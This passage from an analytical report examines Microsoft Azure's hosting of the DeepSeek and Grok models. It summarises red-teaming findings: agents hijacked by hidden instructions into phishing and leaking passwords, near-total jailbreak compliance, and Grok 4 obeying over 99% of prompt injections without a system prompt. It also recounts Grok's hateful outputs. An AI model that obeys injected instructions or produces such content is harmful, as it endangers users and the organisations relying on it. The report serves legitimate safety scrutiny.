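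CAISI also tested AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later evaluation, NIST called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

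CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary welcomed the report as proof that "American AI dominates", so the government was hardly neutral. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain, and it is consistent with what Cisco and Microsoft had found.

None of this directly measures what an Azure customer was using. Singer and colleagues don't say where their copy of R1 was running. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them itself, so it tested the model alone. Azure's default filter would probably have caught some of the jailbreaks.

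One security company, PointGuard AI, tested R1 on Azure with the filters on and off. Its *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1* concludes that the filters help but "Not Nearly Enough", and that R1 is a "high-risk model unsuitable for enterprise use". Parlett (2025), in *AppSOC Research Labs Delivers Damning Verdict on DeepSeek-R1*, attributes the same verdict, in the same words, to a company called AppSOC, so this is probably a single finding. PointGuard AI sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding Microsoft's filters inadequate. Its conclusion is plausible given the gaps in the filter's categories, but a test by someone with no commercial interest in the result would be useful.

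Testing of DeepSeek's V4 in 2026 has been less complete. That spring, CAISI evaluated V4 Pro for capability and cost but not safety, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). In July, it used V4 as a comparison when it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI again ran the weights on its own servers without extra filters, and it cautioned that versions hosted by cloud companies might give different results, especially on security.

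FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). V4 Pro refused every direct request, but when the researchers used jailbreaks, it complied between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject area. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had been written for the previous model, V3.2. FAR.AI did not test V4 on Azure either, but the model's weaknesses are presumably in the weights, which Azure also runs.

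### What Microsoft tells customers now

Since June 2025, customers have been able to compare models on safety leaderboards in Foundry. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced them with a chart that plots each model's safety against its quality. The main ranking uses HarmBench. Other leaderboards cover how well a model detects toxic text and how much it knows about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. Microsoft prioritizes the Direct from Azure models when choosing which ones to include.

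This ranking is more informative than a one-word description in a blog post. But Microsoft puts the HarmBench requests to each model directly, without any jailbreaks and with the filters off. V4 Pro refused every direct request that FAR.AI made, so a model like it could rank near the top even if almost anyone could jailbreak it with a known method. HarmBench is also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks it as saturated. Microsoft warns that such benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in practice.

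Microsoft's model cards have been franker than its launch posts, at least for a while. Its card for *DeepSeek-V3.2* warns that "Microsoft and external researchers" found the model "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful output. The card advises customers to use Azure AI Content Safety and run their own evaluations, but it gives no scores, so they can't tell whether V3.2 is slightly or much worse than the alternatives. *Introducing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2025) described the same model as "fully enterprise-ready" and did not mention a safety evaluation.

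Microsoft's model card *DeepSeek-R1-0528* repeats the same warning and adds that the model's visible reasoning may be more harmful than its final answer. It suggests hiding the reasoning from users. Microsoft's figures for the original R1 support the added warning for some subjects. On chemical and biological prompts, R1's reasoning was harmful 50% of the time and its answers 35.7%.

Microsoft dropped the warnings for V4. Its *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describe the models' efficiency in detail but include no caution about alignment and no safety results. Microsoft says it has evaluated every model it sells directly, so it presumably tested V4 too. FAR.AI's results make it unlikely that Microsoft dropped the warnings because the problem had gone away.

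Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft checks advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. It rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and commits to pausing deployment if it cannot reduce the risk to medium.

Hosting a model doesn't seem to be enough to bring it under the framework. The framework applies to models covered by frontier AI laws, such as the EU AI Act and California's, which mainly impose duties on developers. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes another developer's model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even MAI-DS-R1 would fall far short of that threshold. If its 460,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 2.3 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion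 on which DeepSeek trained R1's base model.

Models that Microsoft only hosts come under its broader Responsible AI programme instead. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft has revised the programme's standard to reflect its different roles in models, platform services and applications. The R1 evaluations, which have been described as rigorous, were part of this programme.

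## Grok: hosting models that Microsoft rated less safe than others

Microsoft never published the results of its pre-launch tests of R1, but it has told customers that its tests found several versions of Grok less safe than other models it sells. It has sold those versions anyway. Grok is therefore a better case for working out how Microsoft uses these tests. Microsoft has delayed one Grok model, added a compulsory safeguard to another and printed warnings on several. There is no sign that it has refused any.

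### Grok 3 and the "white genocide" replies

On 19 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it was adding Grok 3 to Azure. The week before, the Grok chatbot on X had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's system prompt, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that Grok engaged in Holocaust denial that month, and that xAI published the prompt afterwards.

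This was weaker evidence about Azure's Grok 3 than it may seem, because the chatbot on X combines a model with instructions that xAI writes and can change quickly. Azure customers get the model without those instructions and write their own. If xAI's explanation is right, Azure's copy would not have had the fault.

Microsoft's launch post mentioned neither the incident nor any safety results. It presented content filtering as an option and told developers they could "dial the safety settings up or down", with "maximum openness for research" at one end. The Verge's *Microsoft is now hosting xAI's Grok 3 models* said the addition could "prove controversial internally". TechRepublic also raised accuracy as a problem for business customers, citing a Tow Center for Digital Journalism finding that Grok 3 gave inaccurate news citations in 94% of cases.

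### Why Grok 4 took almost twelve weeks

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the instructions for the chatbot on X again, this time on purpose. According to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 9 July, Musk replaced the version of Grok 3 running on X with Grok 4.

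Microsoft was preparing to put Grok 4 on Azure at the time. According to Warren, the posts alarmed people inside the company, and a source described some of the early red-team reports on Grok 4 as "very ugly". Microsoft usually releases OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but it planned a private preview of Grok 4 with a handful of customers. It would not give Warren a statement from a named spokesperson.

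The delay is the best evidence that Microsoft's evaluations can affect a launch, though the effect of the test results is hard to separate from that of the bad publicity. The Hitler posts apparently came from the Grok 3 generation, which Microsoft already sold on Azure, and Warren doesn't mention any action against it. Microsoft may have reasoned that xAI's instructions caused the posts and that its own customers didn't have those instructions. If so, the red-team reports were a better reason than the posts to hold back Grok 4.

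Microsoft released Grok 4 to all Azure customers on 29 September 2025, almost twelve weeks after xAI had launched it, compared with nine days for R1. In its announcement, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design" and had put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". It didn't explain what had changed since the negative reports. It warned that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model" and promised to keep hardening the model and to disclose new safety scores.

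By then Azure already offered three other recent Grok models, including two faster versions of Grok 4. Any caution Microsoft applied to Grok 4 evidently did not delay the other three.

### The warnings on the model cards

In its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft told customers that it still found the released model "less aligned" than others in the Direct from Azure group. It reported a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and said Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models.

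Microsoft's wording became blunter over the following year. The table also draws on Microsoft's cards *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, *grok-4.3* and *grok-4.6*. Cards can change, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Model | Version of the card | Microsoft's finding | Safety messages and content filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | September 2025 | "Less aligned" than other Direct from Azure models | Customers "should" use both |
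| Grok 4.20 | May 2026 | Repeats a "less aligned" finding about Grok 4.1 | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | June 2026 | "Less safe" than other Direct from Azure models | Microsoft requires both |
| Grok 4.3 | September 2026 | "Less safe" than other Direct from Azure models | Microsoft requires both |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | None | No requirement stated |

"Less safe" is clearer than "less aligned", which a purchasing manager could easily mistake for a technicality. For Grok 4.3, Microsoft also names the kinds of content it is worried about: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and the glorification of self-harm. Its content filter covers these subjects, so the filter at least targets the right problem. But Microsoft concedes that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

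The card also reports "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for Grok 4.3 than for other models. Its text doesn't give the rates, and refers customers to a benchmark tab and a chart. The rates should be in the text because a company might accept a model that fails against 10% of attacks when its rivals fail against 5%, but refuse one that fails against 80%.

The card for the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 is less useful because its warning is about Grok 4.1. It also describes the model as weaker at complex problems than "the reasoning variant". Somebody seems to have copied the text from an older card. Customers could not tell whether Microsoft had tested 4.20 and found the same problem.

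Grok 4.6 reached Foundry on 26 August 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Three days later, its model card listed uses to avoid, such as medical decisions without human oversight, but had no safety finding. The omission does not mean that Microsoft found 4.6 as safe as its other models or withdrew its statements about earlier versions. The card may have been unfinished, or Microsoft may have stopped including such findings, since its cards for DeepSeek's V4 models lack the warnings it gave for V3.2.

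Customers who read only the launch posts would have learned much less. Moneypenny (2026) wrote in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* that Grok 4.1 Fast "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing", which was cautious wording given that Microsoft had already run the tests. In April, Moneypenny (2026) invited customers in *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* to "operationalize" advanced models "with confidence" and mentioned no adverse finding. Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* relays Microsoft's praise for 4.3 in legal analysis and financial work, and its assurance that every deployment includes safety protections. For Grok 4.6, Microsoft again described capabilities and governance but gave no safety result.

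### The prompt that customers cannot switch off

Microsoft did more than warn customers about Grok 4.1 Fast. Its deployment of the model adds a safety prompt that customers cannot disable, and Microsoft expects them not to try to get around it. Nine months earlier, it had been advertising safety settings that customers could adjust.

A July 2025 test of Grok 4 suggests why Microsoft might have thought this worthwhile. SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the model with no system prompt, a light one and a much stricter one. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reports that with no system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety. It also followed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attacks, which slip commands into the text a model is processing. OpenAI's GPT-4o,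 also without a system prompt, scored 33% for security and 18% for safety.

SplxAI then added a light prompt, of the sort an ordinary software company might write, and Grok 4's scores rose to about 90% for security and 98% for safety. The stricter prompt improved them only slightly more. Dorian Granoša, who led the research, concluded that "a few dozen lines of text" could be the difference between chaos and control.

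These figures strongly support making a safety prompt compulsory. Any reasonable safety prompt provides most of the benefit, and the customers most at risk are those who would not have written one. With a compulsory prompt, Microsoft can protect them without retraining the model or relying on them to read the model card.

I would not be right to treat the 98% as a measure of what Microsoft's prompt achieves, however.

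SplxAI tested an earlier model with a differently worded prompt, and it sells security services, so it had an interest in showing that prompts need expert attention. It also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. A safety prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and xAI's experience in July showed that a few lines of instructions can push Grok towards hateful text as well as away from it.

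Microsoft's June 2026 card for Grok 4.1 Fast does not mention the compulsory prompt and requires customers to supply their own safety messages. The prompt may still be there, but customers would not learn about it from the card.

### When a chatbot insults a customer

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a customer-service chatbot on Grok 4.3. A man with a Polish surname asks why his sofa is late, and the chatbot replies with an insult about Poles. The duties of the retailer, Microsoft and xAI come mostly from the model card and from the code of conduct that Microsoft imposes on customers of its AI services (April 2025 version).

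xAI has the least to do. Microsoft writes on the card that xAI "seeks to mitigate" its models' risks through evaluations and safeguards, and refers readers to xAI's own model card for details. Neither document obliges xAI to do anything about this particular reply, and under Microsoft's data terms xAI would not see it. xAI may owe Microsoft more under the contract between them.

Microsoft tested the model, published its finding and supplied the filter. The filter should block the insult unless it classifies the insult as mere stereotyping, which the default settings allow. Microsoft says on the model card that the filter probably won't catch everything.

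The retailer has a much longer list of duties. It must:

- use both a system safety message and Azure AI Content Safety;
- put strong technical controls on what goes into and comes out of the chatbot;
- test the chatbot thoroughly and continuously, with appropriate human oversight;
- tell people that they are talking to an AI;
- give them a way to report problems, and respond reasonably when they do.

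Microsoft also advises the retailer to run its own evaluation before launch. The retailer plainly broke the rules if it skipped the safety message or switched off the filter, but its position is less clear if it did everything on the list. The code prohibits content that insults people on the basis of national origin, and it applies to a model's output as well as customers' input. But Microsoft asks customers to comply "in good faith", which a careful retailer could say it had done.

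Another clause prohibits using Microsoft's services where a system is "likely to generate undesired content due to limitations in the models". Microsoft has told the retailer that Grok 4.3 carries a higher risk of producing hateful content. Read strictly, the clause could make choosing Grok 4.3 for a public chatbot a violation in itself, even though Microsoft sells the model for building applications. Microsoft probably doesn't intend that, but it can cut off customers it deems in violation "at Microsoft's sole discretion".

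Microsoft's own rules give the retailer nearly all the responsibility for a fault that it did not create and cannot train out of the model, though a court could divide legal liability differently. The man waiting for his sofa can complain to the retailer, but he has no contract with Microsoft or xAI and has probably never heard of the model card.

### The argument against selling Grok

The general objection to Microsoft's marketplace is that a host passes the risk to its customers when it sells a model it has found less safe than others. Warning customers does not protect the people they serve, and the host's name makes the model look more trustworthy than its test results justify. Microsoft should therefore fix such models or leave them out.

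Microsoft's model cards show that it knew Grok was less safe than other models. But that is a relative ranking, and some model in any catalog will rank lowest. The objection holds only if Grok is unacceptably unsafe for the uses Microsoft sells it for, and Microsoft has not said what it considers unacceptable. A company using Grok to sort its own invoices runs little risk from the model's tendency to produce hateful jokes.

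The retailer's list of duties supports the claim that risk passes to customers. This can be fair, because the retailer knows who will use its chatbot, can test it on real questions about sofas, and can choose another model from the same catalog. Microsoft's disclosure makes that choice possible, and many sellers would not volunteer that one of their products was rated less safe than the others. But the launch posts mostly leave the finding out, so the choice depends on someone opening the model card.

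Disclosure does nothing for the man with the sofa, and this seems to me the hardest point for Microsoft to answer.

 

Microsoft's best reply is that it doesn't rely on disclosure alone. The filter and the compulsory prompt work whether or not anyone has read the model card. They reduce the risk to users without removing it, and Microsoft could reduce it further by barring customers from using the riskiest models in public chatbots.

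The complaint about Microsoft's name is also fair. The Grok 4.3 card carries the heading "Secure and managed by Microsoft" and describes the group as a "select portfolio" before it gives the finding that the model is less safe. "Secure" presumably refers to the infrastructure, but a hurried buyer could think it describes the model. Warren notes that Azure matters to xAI because it gives the company direct access to Microsoft's business customers.

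Defenders of hosting can argue that refusing Grok would not have kept it from businesses. xAI sells access directly, and Oracle's cloud also offers Grok. CyberScoop reports that the US Defense Department named xAI as one of four recipients of AI contracts about a week after the Hitler posts began. Customers who went directly to xAI would lose Microsoft's filter and perhaps never see an independent safety finding. This argument is weaker for Grok than for R1, whose weights anyone could download. xAI controls who hosts its proprietary models, which gives a large cloud company that wants to sell them some bargaining power. Microsoft could have required a safer model before adding Grok to its catalog, and its month of work with xAI on Grok 4 may have been an attempt to get one.

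Microsoft deserves some credit for delaying Grok 4, since a host that cared only about sales would have launched it in July. It would deserve more if it had published what it achieved in the extra weeks.

### Who has criticised Microsoft

Few named critics have made this argument about Azure. Eric Bailey, a senior designer at Microsoft-owned GitHub, came closest. When GitHub added xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, Bailey wrote on Mastodon that the company had pushed the model through with a superficial security check, against the wishes of an engineering team. GitHub responded, according to Techzine, that the model had undergone a full review under Microsoft's Responsible AI standards, including automated evaluations and manual testing. Azure sells the same model, but Bailey was objecting to its use in Copilot.

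Grok's biggest scandal came in January 2026, when users made sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Governments around the world protested (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Researchers had found the tool producing thousands of such images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics called "insulting", and on 14 January it announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Months later, WIRED still found explicit AI images of celebrities on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

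Critics argued that Apple and Google were enabling harm by hosting the X and Grok apps in their app stores, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Atlantic pressed X's investors, according to Futurism. It was reasonable to leave Azure out, because Apple and Google distributed the apps that made the sexual deepfakes, while the Grok models described in Azure's model cards accept images but produce only text.

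The scandal was still relevant to Microsoft because it showed how xAI behaved when its safeguards failed. Quartz asked whether Grok's record, which it said would be "disqualifying in a different corporate ecosystem", would ever matter to business buyers. Microsoft's conduct suggests that the record did not matter very much. On 27 February 2026, about six weeks after xAI announced its restrictions, Microsoft moved Grok 4 from preview to general availability, calling it "production-ready", and added Grok 4.1 Fast with its compulsory prompt. By September it was testing Grok in Word and Excel under system prompts that Microsoft writes itself. On Azure, it largely leaves that work to customers.
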